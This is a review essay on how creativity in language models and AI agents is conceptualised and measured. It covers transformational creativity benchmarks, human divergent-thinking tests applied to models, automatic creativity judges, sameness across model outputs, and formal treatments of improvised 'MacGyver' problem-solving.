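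In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that current language-model agents are capable of combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. A model chooses each action by predicting what is likely to come next, so it follows the patterns of its domain and does not break them. Agents can now write new tools for themselves, but because the same model writes the tools, they expect the tools to fill gaps in the existing space rather than transform it.

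They distinguish between interpolating between known examples, extrapolating beyond them, and hyperpolating, which means going outside the dimensions along which the examples vary. Someone who had seen only flat shapes and thought of a solid would be hyperpolating. In their view, transformational creativity requires hyperpolation. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, derived a new formula in theoretical physics by finding a pattern in simpler expressions, which they class as extrapolation.

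A series of likely steps can end in an idea that nobody has had before, which weakens the argument from prediction. For example, "Benzene is a ring" consists of ordinary words, and it might even be a likely next sentence after a page of evidence that no chain of carbon atoms fits the data. Franceschelli and Musolesi also accept that further training could move a model away from human patterns, and developers now routinely train models by rewarding correct or useful results. Whether models can transform a conceptual space is therefore an empirical question.

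### Attempts to produce and measure transformation

One way to supply the missing rules is to have the model write them down. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a method that separates a problem's fixed requirements, H, from assumptions that may change, R. An ordinary search looks for a solution under R. The transformational search first generates an alternative set of assumptions, R′, and then looks for a solution under R′. It keeps a change only if the task and its core difficulty stay the same and the change allows a meaningfully different set of solutions.

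This is close to Wiggins's search among rules, and it prevents a model from succeeding by making the problem easier without stating the change. But the assumptions a model writes down may not be the ones that were limiting its answers. A method can also be designed for transformation without achieving it. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey that sorts such methods by Boden's three types, warns that its labels describe tendencies, not guaranteed outcomes.

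Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tried to measure the three types with mathematics problems. They trained models on one set of problems and tested them on another that was harder, combined two skills, or called for a different strategy. For example, a model might learn to go through cases one by one to count the five-letter words that can be made from a limited supply of letters. It would then have to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters if no letter may appear n times. Going through the cases is now laborious, and it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

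Training Qwen models noticeably improved their performance on harder problems of a familiar type, but made little or no difference on problems that needed a new strategy. These were 2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The test also measures less than its label implies, because subtracting the unwanted cases is a standard trick that doesn't change the rules of mathematics. In Wiggins's terms, the model has to change T, its technique, but not R, the rules.

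Plot twists in fiction offer another possible test. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) mentions them as a literary case of transformational creativity, and a benchmark called TwistBench is built around them. A good twist makes readers revise what they believed about the story, but it doesn't necessarily change the rules of the genre. Agatha Christie changed those rules when she made the narrator of a detective novel the murderer, whereas a model that writes another such novel is exploring a space she opened up. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists TwistBench and OMEGA among the first attempts to evaluate transformational creativity, which it still calls understudied.

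The most thorough attempt to apply a scale based on Boden's ideas is *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which gave ten machine-learning competitions to agents running on GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. The agents could submit up to ten successive solutions, and three trained annotators rated how far each solution departed from the agent's earlier ones, from 0 for routine to 4 for transformational. Adjusting a setting counted as routine, while moving from a single model to a carefully tested combination of several counted as exploratory. The annotators agreed fairly well (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-5's own ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73.

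The study also comes close to what Berrar and Schuster wanted, because it followed each agent from one solution to the next. Novelty fell over time for both people and agents as they settled on an approach and refined it, and it fell faster for the agents. In one run, an agent classifying diseased cassava leaves reached the highest possible score for novelty relative to human work by its fourth solution. It then kept refining that approach and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

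To measure H-creativity, Bhushan and colleagues compared the agents' solutions with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions for each competition. GPT-5 averaged 1.42 out of 4 for novelty, compared with 0.74 for human gold medallists, but only about 21 percent of its runs reached medal standard. More novel solutions tended to win better medals among the human medallists, but not among the agents.

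A high novelty score means little unless the evaluator also measures value, as a control experiment shows. The researchers took solutions that agents had written for one competition and scored their novelty as if they were entries in a different one. These averaged 2.39, well above GPT-5's average of 1.42 on the right problems. The comparison supports the claim that the agents were not producing solutions at random, but it also shows that an agent can score high on novelty by answering the wrong question.

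The annotators compared each solution with the same agent's earlier attempts, so even a solution that scored 4 would have transformed only the agent's own approach. An evaluator needs to know how much of a field depends on a rule to tell whether a change to it is trivial or fundamental. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) represents scientific ideas as a graph and proves that changes to the graph's axioms have the most potential to transform the rest. This fits examples such as non-Euclidean geometry, where mathematicians gave up an assumption about parallel lines and had to rebuild much of what depended on it. The theory could help judges compare two discoveries, but somebody has to draw the graph first, and experts may disagree about which assumptions are basic.

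Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone can design a general test, because inventing tasks that require a new dimension is itself a transformational act. They suspect that the best evidence would be an achievement nobody had set as a task, such as a new style of art, a new way of programming or a new geometry. Bhushan and colleagues note that OpenAI has since reported substantial progress by one of its models on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A solution to such a problem is H-creative even if it changes no rules. It would count as transformational if mathematicians had to give up an assumption to accept it, or if it changed how they worked afterwards, which may take years to become clear.

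## Human creativity tests given to language models

Most psychologists who test creativity in people follow the American psychologist J. P. Guilford in measuring divergent thinking, which means producing many varied answers to an open-ended question. The tests take minutes and many thousands of people have taken them, so a machine's score can be compared with human scores. Language models given these tests have often scored above the average person.

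### What people do in the tests

In the Alternative Uses Task, people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, where building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one.

Researchers usually score answers on up to four measures. Fluency is the number of answers, and elaboration is how detailed they are. For originality, raters judge how unusual each answer is. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, people had six minutes to list unusual uses for a pen, and three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Flexibility is the number of different categories among the answers. In *The impact of binaural beats on creativity*, for example, making a paper hat and doing origami both count as folding,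 while writing a note belongs to another category.

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from 1966, are a larger set of verbal and drawing exercises. A person might have to imagine the consequences of an improbable event or finish an incomplete picture. Human raters score these responses too.

The Divergent Association Task, or DAT, which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no raters. People write down ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, without using a dictionary. As *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* explains, a program keeps the first seven valid words and averages the distance in meaning over all 21 pairs. It represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the company the word keeps in a huge body of text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is near 1 for words that people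 use in similar ways and near 0 for unrelated ones. The score is:

DAT = average over all pairs of 100 × (1 − cosine of the pair)

Suppose a list contained only "dog", "cat" and "treaty", with made-up cosines of 0.80 for dog and cat, 0.10 for dog and treaty, and 0.06 for cat and treaty. The distances are 20, 90 and 94, so the score is 68. If the person had written "gravel" instead of "cat", with cosines of 0.15 to dog and 0.05 to treaty, the distances would be 85, 90 and 95, and the score would be 90. The 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' data averaged about 81.

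The argument for these tests is that they seem to predict people's later achievements. Zhuo and colleagues cite evidence that divergent thinking predicts creative achievement, and *Education shapes the structure of semantic memory and impacts creative thinking* cites evidence that it also predicts academic achievement. People who score well on the DAT also tend to do well on the Alternative Uses Task and even on problems with a single right answer. But Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, regard the link between divergent thinking and creativity as unproven even for people. Finishing a novel takes judgement and persistence that listing ten words for the DAT does not, so the link is probably weak at best.

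### Scores above the human average

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of people on the DAT. They set the model to always choose its most likely next word, so this figure describes essentially one list. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, collected 500 lists from each model and compared them with lists from 100,000 people. GPT-4 again beat the human average. At a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, it averaged 85.6, higher than 72 percent of people's scores.

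Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues stress that no model they tested, including some from 2025, beat the average score of the top half of people. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is higher than about 79 percent of all scores, so a model could outscore three in four people and still fall below it.

Results on the Alternative Uses Task are more mixed. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues describe one study in which people beat GPT-3.5 and another, scored differently, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people. A comparison of 100 people with six chatbots found little difference overall. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), which lists many such studies, calls their findings contradictory. On the Torrance tests, GPT-4 scored in the top 1 percent for originality and fluency.

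*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed this research and found that models beat average people in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. The average model response would be better than 69 percent of people's responses at the low end of that range and 99 percent at the high end. The method of testing probably matters a great deal, because estimates of the same advantage vary so much.

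Larger models don't always do better. Zhuo and colleagues gave the DAT to 35 models, 700 times each, and found that scores rose with size but by less and less. Their fitted curve peaks at around 100 billion parameters and then falls, but a curve of this type has to turn down somewhere, and they had to guess the sizes of the closed models. The company that built a model mattered at least as much as its size. At equal size, the Mistral models scored about 12.5 points above the Qwen models, nearly twice the standard deviation among people. This gap more likely reflects a difference in which words the models tend to choose than a difference in creativity.

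### Random nouns score higher still

The most damaging result for the DAT comes from *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026), which scored 500 lists of randomly chosen nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, the same way as the models' lists. No model family outscored the random lists at any temperature.

The DAT normally uses GloVe embeddings, which tend to exaggerate the distance between rare words. Random lists contain many rare words, so GloVe could have inflated their scores, including in Chen and Ding's study, where random lists had also generally outscored GPT-4. Nakajima and colleagues therefore used SBERT embeddings, which are less sensitive to how common a word is, and the random lists still scored higher.

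Random lists score well because most pairs of nouns are unrelated. People find the task hard because each word brings related words to mind. Someone who has just written "dog" has to think past "cat", "lead" and "kennel", and the rules forbid looking for unrelated words in a dictionary. A person's score therefore partly reflects how they search their memory. A program that picks words at random has no associations to avoid, so its high score doesn't reflect that kind of search.

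Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also asked the models for ten words without mentioning that the words should differ, and every model scored lower than it did under the DAT instructions. The models were evidently responding to the request, not picking words blindly. But if a list made without any thought can outscore every model, a high score is poor evidence of creativity.

Nakajima and colleagues also told the models to maximise their score on the Divergent Association Task, giving the test's name but not its rules. Most model families scored higher than under the normal instructions. The most likely reason is that the models' training data included descriptions of the test and how it is scored.

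### Adding a cue word

Psychologists commonly require a creative idea to be appropriate as well as new, much as Boden requires it to be valuable. The DAT does not measure appropriateness, so Nakajima and colleagues built a conditional version that does. The model receives a cue word and must write ten nouns that all relate to the cue but differ from one another as much as possible. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash began its list with fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation and aggregate.

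Novelty is the ordinary DAT score of the first seven valid words. Relevance is 100 × (1 + the cosine between the cue and each word), averaged over the words, so a word unrelated to the cue gets about 100 and a word with a cosine of 0.3 gets 130. A model qualifies only if its average relevance over 539 cues is reliably higher than that of random lists. Qualifying models are ranked by novelty alone.

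The relevance requirement excludes random lists, and every model met it. The smaller, faster model families generally scored highest. The larger ones stayed closer to the cue and varied their words less. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe makes their answers more predictable, but they did not test this.

The ranking depends heavily on the minimum relevance required to qualify. For example, a model with a novelty of 85 and a relevance of 110 would rank above one with 70 and 130, because relevance beyond the minimum doesn't count. Someone who valued both qualities equally might prefer the second model. When Nakajima and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, no family was best on both, and a secondary measure that accounted for both gave the larger families a slight edge. The result is therefore better evidence of a trade-off between novelty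 and relevance than of small models being more creative.

### Remembered answers and unlimited lists

The Alternative Uses Task has a different weakness. Researchers keep using the same few objects, such as bricks, shoes and pens, and decades of papers have printed people's answers. A person who suggests using a brick as a paperweight probably thought of it on the spot, but a model may have read the suggestion many times, in which case the idea is not even P-creative. Raters who see only the answer can't tell whether it was invented or recalled.

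Zhuo and colleagues had the same problem with stories. They gave models the titles and release years of 250 real films, asked for plot summaries, and scored the summaries by the distance in meaning between their words. They acknowledge that a model may have remembered the plot, in which case its score would reflect the screenwriters' creativity rather than its own.

Counting answers is also a poor way to measure a model's creativity. People eventually run out of uses for a brick, and how soon they do reveals something about them, although it also depends on how hard they try, but a model asked for 200 uses will supply 200. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) therefore ignore both the number of ideas and the length of answers, since changing the request can change both.

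Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, dropped fluency for the same reason. They asked 24 models and 24 students for exactly three answers to each item in a test of invented words and metaphors, in which "fur missiles" was one name for angry small dogs. The models scored slightly higher, 0.52 to the students' 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the students were not native speakers of English, and a tool built on GPT-4, itself a language model, scored the answers.

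These problems all arise because psychologists validated the tests on people, who share certain limits. In people, listing many varied uses for an object may correlate with creativity because both draw on a flexible memory. A model can produce such a list by other means, in which case researchers can't use the evidence from people to interpret it.

The best way to check the DAT is to see whether models that score high on it also do better at more demanding tasks. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tried this with haikus, film synopses and very short stories. GPT-4, which had beaten GPT-3.5 on the DAT, beat it again on all three, although human writers did better than both models on the haikus and synopses. This gives the DAT some support, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the main measure of the writing was also distance in meaning, so the two tests should agree anyway.

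### Asking experts about stories

An alternative is to have human readers judge the work. In 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues published the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a checklist that adapts Torrance's approach to short stories. Experts pass or fail each story on each item. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues report that stories by language models passed 3 to 10 times less often than stories by professional writers.

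That result applies to an earlier generation of models. The fine-tuned models in the later contest did much better, but the experts there chose between passages instead of filling in a checklist, so the contest doesn't show how many checklist items a current model would pass.

Tutone and colleagues compared 100 stories that amateurs had posted on a Reddit writing forum with 100 by newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who had written each story, 115 people rated them. On a five-point scale, the models' stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a negligible difference. Readers did find the models' stories more detailed and more authentic. General readers therefore seem to find current models' short stories about as creative as those of hobbyists.

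### Automatic judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use automatic measures instead. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested four of them:

- perplexity, which is how unexpected a language model finds each word;
- the Creativity Index, which is higher when fewer phrases already appear on the web;
- syntactic templates, which measure how often a text repeats the same sentence patterns;
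- a language model acting as judge, which gives marks according to written instructions.

Lu and colleagues assembled a creative set and an uncreative set in each of three areas, story writing, practical problem-solving and research, and checked whether each measure could tell the two apart. None did so reliably in all three areas. The Creativity Index gave the creative stories 0.72 and the uncreative ones 0.53, but the two sets of solutions scored 0.76 and 0.75, and the two sets of research papers scored the same as each other. This makes sense because an ingenious use for a coat hanger can be described in ordinary phrases.

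Even the index's success with stories is doubtful, because people wrote all the creative stories and language models wrote all the uncreative ones. The index may only have detected who wrote them. Model judges were also inconsistent, giving the same item consistent marks only 40 percent of the time when asked to mark it three times.

Tutone and colleagues found that automatic measures also match readers' judgments poorly. Across their 200 stories, the correlation between the Creativity Index and people's creativity ratings was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stories with higher perplexity got slightly lower ratings on most qualities, perhaps because unpredictable prose is tiring to read. But each story had only about two human ratings, and an average of two is so unreliable that even a good measure would have correlated with it weakly.

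The model Tutone and colleagues used as a judge, Llama 3.3, had a more obvious fault, which was that it gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and value. It marked the human stories lower on all eleven qualities, including surprise, where readers had put them slightly ahead. Its marks were also high in general. The human stories averaged 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, which leaves little room to distinguish a good story from a dull one. They tested only this one judge, which is now an old model, and newer ones may be better. Still, a study that relies on a model's marks to report that models beat people needs to show that its judge isn't simply biased towards machine prose. For this reason, the models' narrow win in Dinu and colleagues' study is hard to interpret.

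Some automatic scores do better. Tan and colleagues had three people compare the range of ideas that different models offered for 50 practical problems. Their proposed measure agreed moderately well with the majority view, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while measures based on word overlap reached only about 0.35. Their measure scores many answers to the same question together, whereas nearly all of the others score one answer at a time.

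### Sameness across many answers

Judging answers one at a time can miss how similar a model's answers are to each other. If a thousand people ask a model for a metaphor and each receives the same good one, every rater may give it high marks. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes this pattern, in which outputs seem creative individually but are very uniform as a collection.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90 percent of the DAT lists by GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4. GPT-4 itself used "microscope" in 70 percent of its lists. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4 percent of their lists. The DAT formula does not measure this repetition across lists because it compares only words within the same list.

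Comparing one model with a whole population is a little unfair. A person who took the test 500 times, and forgot each attempt before starting the next, might also keep writing "ocean". It would be more worrying if different models from competing companies all gave the same answers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that language models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. They had 25 models answer 100 such requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each. They measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings of whole responses. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began advertising a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen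 models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, though some called it a weaver.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same question will be far more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. They selected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent of them above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are more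 alike than a shared topic and format would explain, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed that the time metaphors formed two clusters. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over many other images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90.2 percent used the river and 3.3 percent used weaving. These results correct the earlier paper but give little reason to consider the models more inventive.

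Nobody knows how often people would choose the river. It is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a crowd of people might choose it nearly as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests, but did not use the answers because they suspected that most had come from language models. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) addresses the related problem of shared style. It asks for uses for a rope in phrases of at most five words and puts every answer into the same sentence before measuring similarity, so that a model's habitual phrasing has less influence on the result.

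The sameness depends partly on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor that most models would choose and then avoid it. Across twelve topics, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been due to chance. A user can therefore get a less common metaphor fairly easily, but the models do not seem to have many more ideas to offer.

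Tan and colleagues measure a model's stock of ideas directly, using semantic entropy. They ask the model for ten possible next steps towards solving a problem, group the steps that mean the same thing, and calculate how evenly the model's probability is spread over the groups. If all ten steps are rewordings of one idea, the entropy is 0. If the steps are equally likely, the entropy is ln 2 (about 0.69) when they divide evenly between two ideas and ln 10 (about 2.30) when all ten are different. Rewording an idea or writing at greater length does not raise the score. By this measure, larger and newer models were no more varied than smaller and older ones, and sometimes less so.

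A model could still get a high entropy by proposing ten different ideas that would never work. Tan and colleagues therefore judge separately whether the final solution is feasible, safe and effective. This is much easier to judge for a practical problem than for a metaphor.

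## MacGyver problems: improvising when stuck

It is easier to judge whether a practical idea works than whether a metaphor is fresh, because the idea can be tested. In 2016, Bringsjord and Atriya Sen described a kind of creativity suited to practical tasks. They named it m-creativity after MacGyver, the secret agent in an American television series who gets out of trouble with whatever is lying around. An m-creative agent solves a problem on the spot by using objects in ways their makers did not foresee.

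In the first episode, a heavy steel beam blocks MacGyver's way. He cuts the end off a fire hose, ties a knot in it, runs it under the beam and turns on the water. The pressure in the hose lifts the beam far enough for him to swing it aside.

### Does intelligence require improvisation?

Bringsjord and Sen wanted to show that a manufacturer who promises an intelligent self-driving car has also promised a creative one, so they needed a kind of creativity that intelligence requires. They considered the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes only if its designers cannot explain its output, far too demanding. In their view, Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, were both intelligent, yet the engineers who built them fully understood how they worked. They also rejected musical creativity and a grasp of advanced logic, since no carmaker needs its cars to have either.

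The case for m-creativity uses a puzzle that the psychologist Sam Glucksberg described in 1968. The subject gets a low-voltage circuit with a lamp, a switch and a gap in the wire. The only tool is a metal screwdriver, provided for tightening the switch's terminals. The solution is to lay the screwdriver across the gap so current flows through the metal.

Imagine a robot, advertised as intelligent, that tightens the terminals and then says it cannot work out how to light the lamp. It uses every object well for its intended purpose but fails every puzzle of this kind. Bringsjord and Sen think this robot is clearly not intelligent. If they are right, any intelligent agent in ordinary human surroundings must be m-creative.

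This is convincing only if the robot fails every such puzzle. A single failure shows very little, because people often fail these puzzles too. They fail because of what psychologists call functional fixedness, the habit of seeing an object only in its usual role.

Deep Blue also weakens the argument. It could not use tools, so if it was intelligent, intelligence does not require m-creativity either. Bringsjord and Sen can answer that their claim covers only agents that operate among everyday objects. That is reasonable, but then Deep Blue is no longer a good reason to drop the Lovelace standard. They would need a different example, such as an intelligent household robot whose engineers understand it.

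They also define m-creativity so that "shallow" techniques such as deep learning cannot achieve it. It is better to ignore this part of the definition, because experiments can test what trained systems can do.

In their driving example, Bringsjord was descending a steep, icy hill in Troy, New York, when his car slid into a snowbank. He could not back up or drive down normally, so he let the car roll about fifteen feet at a time, steering into the kerb and the snowbank to stop.

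### From m-creativity to autonomy

Bringsjord and Sen also argue that m-creativity implies autonomy. They reason that an m-creative solution has no precedent, so the designers cannot have anticipated it. The designers may understand it afterwards, but the machine has gone beyond anything they specifically planned, which gives it "a kind of minimal autonomy". This is a very low bar for autonomy. Deep Blue could only play chess, yet its engineers could not have predicted most of its moves.

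They also hold that an autonomous agent must have been able to do otherwise, and that an m-creative agent meets this condition because its solution was not a foregone conclusion. But a solution can surprise everybody and still be the only one the program could have produced from its inputs. Given the same circuit repeatedly, the program may lay the screwdriver across the gap the same way every time.

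Finally, they suggest measuring autonomy instead of defining it. They would record everything the car has done as a string of symbols, s, and use the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K(s), as the car's degree of autonomy. K(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s. A car cruising along a motorway produces a repetitive string, which a short program can reproduce. A car that keeps improvising produces a less regular string and scores higher.

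A car that swerves at random would almost certainly score higher still, because random behaviour has no pattern for a short program to exploit. The score also doesn't depend on who makes the decisions. If a person steered a car down the icy hill by remote control, the string would be the same as if the car had found its own way down, so the score would be the same, even though only the second car is autonomous.

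The argument that autonomy in a messy environment requires some m-creativity is more convincing than the reverse. A machine that works alone will sooner or later meet a situation that nobody planned for, and if it cannot improvise, it will have to call for help. But autonomy also requires much else, so on this view a test of improvisation is better at identifying machines that are not ready to work alone than machines that are.

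In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) argue that space probes, search-and-rescue robots and helpers for the elderly need resourcefulness, and that neither the variants of the Turing Test nor the usual robot contests measure it. Their example of resourcefulness is a man whose only suit is covered in lint. He winds duct tape around its roll, sticky side out, and rolls it over the suit.

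### Problems outside an agent's knowledge

A year later, Sarathy and Scheutz (2018), in *MacGyver Problems*, developed a formal definition in the language of automated planning. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. Their definition uses three collections of states and actions, each inside the one before:

- the universe, U, is everything that any agent could perceive or do;
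- the world, W, is what one kind of agent could perceive or do with its particular sensors and limbs;
- the agent's subdomain, Σ, is the part of W that the agent is aware of at the moment.

A MacGyver problem is one whose goal the agent could reach in W but cannot reach in Σ. Let Reach(W) be all the states that the agent could get to from the start using anything in W, and Reach(Σ) the states it could get to using only what it is aware of. Then at least one state in Reach(W) satisfies the goal, and no state in Reach(Σ) does. (The published formula requires every state that is in Reach(W) but not in Reach(Σ) to satisfy the goal, which cannot be what they meant.)

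Whether something is a MacGyver problem therefore depends on the agent. Tightening a screw is routine for a robot with a screwdriver. If the screwdriver is missing and the robot's model of the world doesn't include the fact that a coin fits the slot, the same job becomes a MacGyver problem. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up a block does not have a MacGyver problem, because it has no arms and cannot achieve the goal by any means.

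To solve a MacGyver problem, the agent has to enlarge Σ, which it can do by observing, experimenting, taking advice or reflecting on its own abilities. Sarathy and Scheutz call a combination of actions and enlargements an "insightful strategy" if it makes the goal reachable. They took the idea partly from Wiggins's distinction between searching a conceptual space and changing its rules.

MacGyver problems and m-creativity do not always occur together. If the robot with the circuit already knows that its screwdriver is metal and that any piece of metal can bridge a gap, the solution lies inside Σ and the robot only has to find it. Using the screwdriver is m-creative, but the puzzle is not a MacGyver problem. A robot that discovers a light switch behind a curtain may have solved a MacGyver problem without m-creativity, because it used the switch as its maker intended.

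### Cup World

Sarathy and Scheutz illustrate their definition with a robot arm, a block and a cup on a table. The robot has to move the block from location L1 to location L3. It has a single action, pick-and-place, which would do this at once, but the gripper is not allowed to touch the block. They describe how the robot might get past this:

1. It breaks pick-and-place into its parts, which are reaching, grasping, lifting, moving across, setting down and releasing. It plans again with these smaller actions and fails, because grasping the block means touching it.
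2. It tries the easier problem of moving the block without picking it up. Moving an object across the table normally requires holding it in the air first. The robot drops this requirement, tries the new action on the cup and finds that the cup slides. It has learned to nudge.
3. It relaxes other requirements. Setting an object down normally requires an empty space, but without that rule the robot can turn the cup over and set it down on top of the block. The block disappears from view.
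4. It takes the disappearance as a clue that the cup and the block now stand in some relation it has no name for, and it adds an action, "cover", that produces this relation. A person might later tell it that the word is "enclosed".
5. It experiments further and learns that nudging a cup that encloses a block moves both. It can now cover the block and slide the cup to L3.

Each step uses a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as breaking up habitual sequences or paying attention to anomalies. The example makes the process look easier than it is because Sarathy and Scheutz wrote it knowing the answer. Their robot relaxes only the requirements that matter, whereas a real one might spend a long time trying useless changes, such as letting go of the cup in mid-air. They say that the example is not a general method and that nobody had one.

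### How hard are these problems to recognise?

Sarathy and Scheutz also state that deciding whether a given problem is a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. Even a short description can allow a vast number of states. For example, 20 objects and one three-place relation give 20³ = 8,000 facts that can each be true or false, and so 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

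Sarathy and Scheutz left out the proof in 2018 but had sketched it the year before. A problem is a MacGyver problem if it has no plan in Σ but has one in W, so deciding this takes at most two searches. Each search is an ordinary planning problem that needs at most exponential memory, so both together also need at most exponential memory.

To show that the question really can be this hard, they convert ordinary planning problems into questions about MacGyver problems. Let Σ be the original planning problem, and let W be the same thing with one extra goal state that the agent can reach from anywhere. The goal is now always reachable in W, so this is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original problem has no solution. Anyone with a cheap way to recognise MacGyver problems would therefore have a cheap way to find out whether any planning problem is solvable. (The printed proof has the equivalence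 backwards, but the theorem survives, because a procedure that can answer yes or no can just as easily give the opposite answer.)

Sarathy and Scheutz conclude from this result that agents need heuristics, probably a whole family of them. The conclusion is right, but the theorem is not the best reason for it. Ordinary planning in the same language is also EXPSPACE-complete, so the theorem does not show that MacGyver problems are any harder. It also assumes full descriptions of both Σ and W, whereas a stuck agent has only Σ. The agent needs heuristics because it does not know what it is missing, and so could not carry out the check even with unlimited memory.

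Sarathy and Scheutz suggest combining several kinds of measure to grade agents. Examiners could rate a problem's difficulty by the distance from start to goal or by the number of dead ends. They could rate a solution by its length, its elegance, or how many changes to Σ it needed. An agent that got partway through a very hard problem might then outscore one that finished several easy ones. Examiners should also allow for the limits of the agent's body and check whether it uses what it learned from one problem on the next. Sarathy and Scheutz also suggest a contest in which agents invent problems for each other.

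Some of these measures require the examiner to know what is in Σ, which is easy in Cup World because somebody wrote down everything the robot knows.

### Everyday predicaments in words

Most tests for language models don't use the formal definition. In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of the same name by having GPT-4 write everyday predicaments, add constraints that ruled out the obvious solution, and then add useless objects as distractions. People checked the results. Of the 1,683 problems, 377 had no solution, and 1,073 of the rest required using an object in an unconventional way.

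In one problem, you want to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room. You have foil, a hairdryer, an electric kettle, an iron that must not touch the pizza directly, and less promising objects such as socks and a notepad. A human participant wrapped the pizza in foil and ironed it. GPT-4 proposed boiling the kettle and using the steam.

Tian and colleagues gave a sample of 323 problems to seven models and 252 people in Britain. A randomly chosen human answer was right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 percent for most of the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored highest among the models but below the average person. People examined 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions and found that the most common fault, at 42 percent, was using a tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling tape to broken glasses.

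These models are now several generations old, and even at the time GPT-4's result was less bad than it looks. On solvable problems, GPT-4 was slightly better than people at finding a solution that worked, although its solutions were more often inefficient. People scored higher overall because GPT-4 seldom noticed that a problem was impossible. Noticing this is useful, but it is a different skill from improvising, so a score that combines the two is hard to interpret.

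Other tests use problems that take many steps to solve. *EscapeBench* (2024) puts language models in text-based escape rooms, where they have to find unusual uses for objects and work out what they should be trying to do. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), the agent has to call real software functions to complete deliberately unfamiliar tasks, and it gets information about each task a little at a time.

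*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the moment of insight. Each of its 14,000 tasks describes a predicament and lists the objects at hand, with the physical properties of their parts. The model has to pick the right part of the right object, such as the sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, the ten models tested picked the right object 51 percent of the time, but picked both the right object and the right part only 19 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B did best at picking both, with 26 percent, while GPT-5.2 scored 18 percent.

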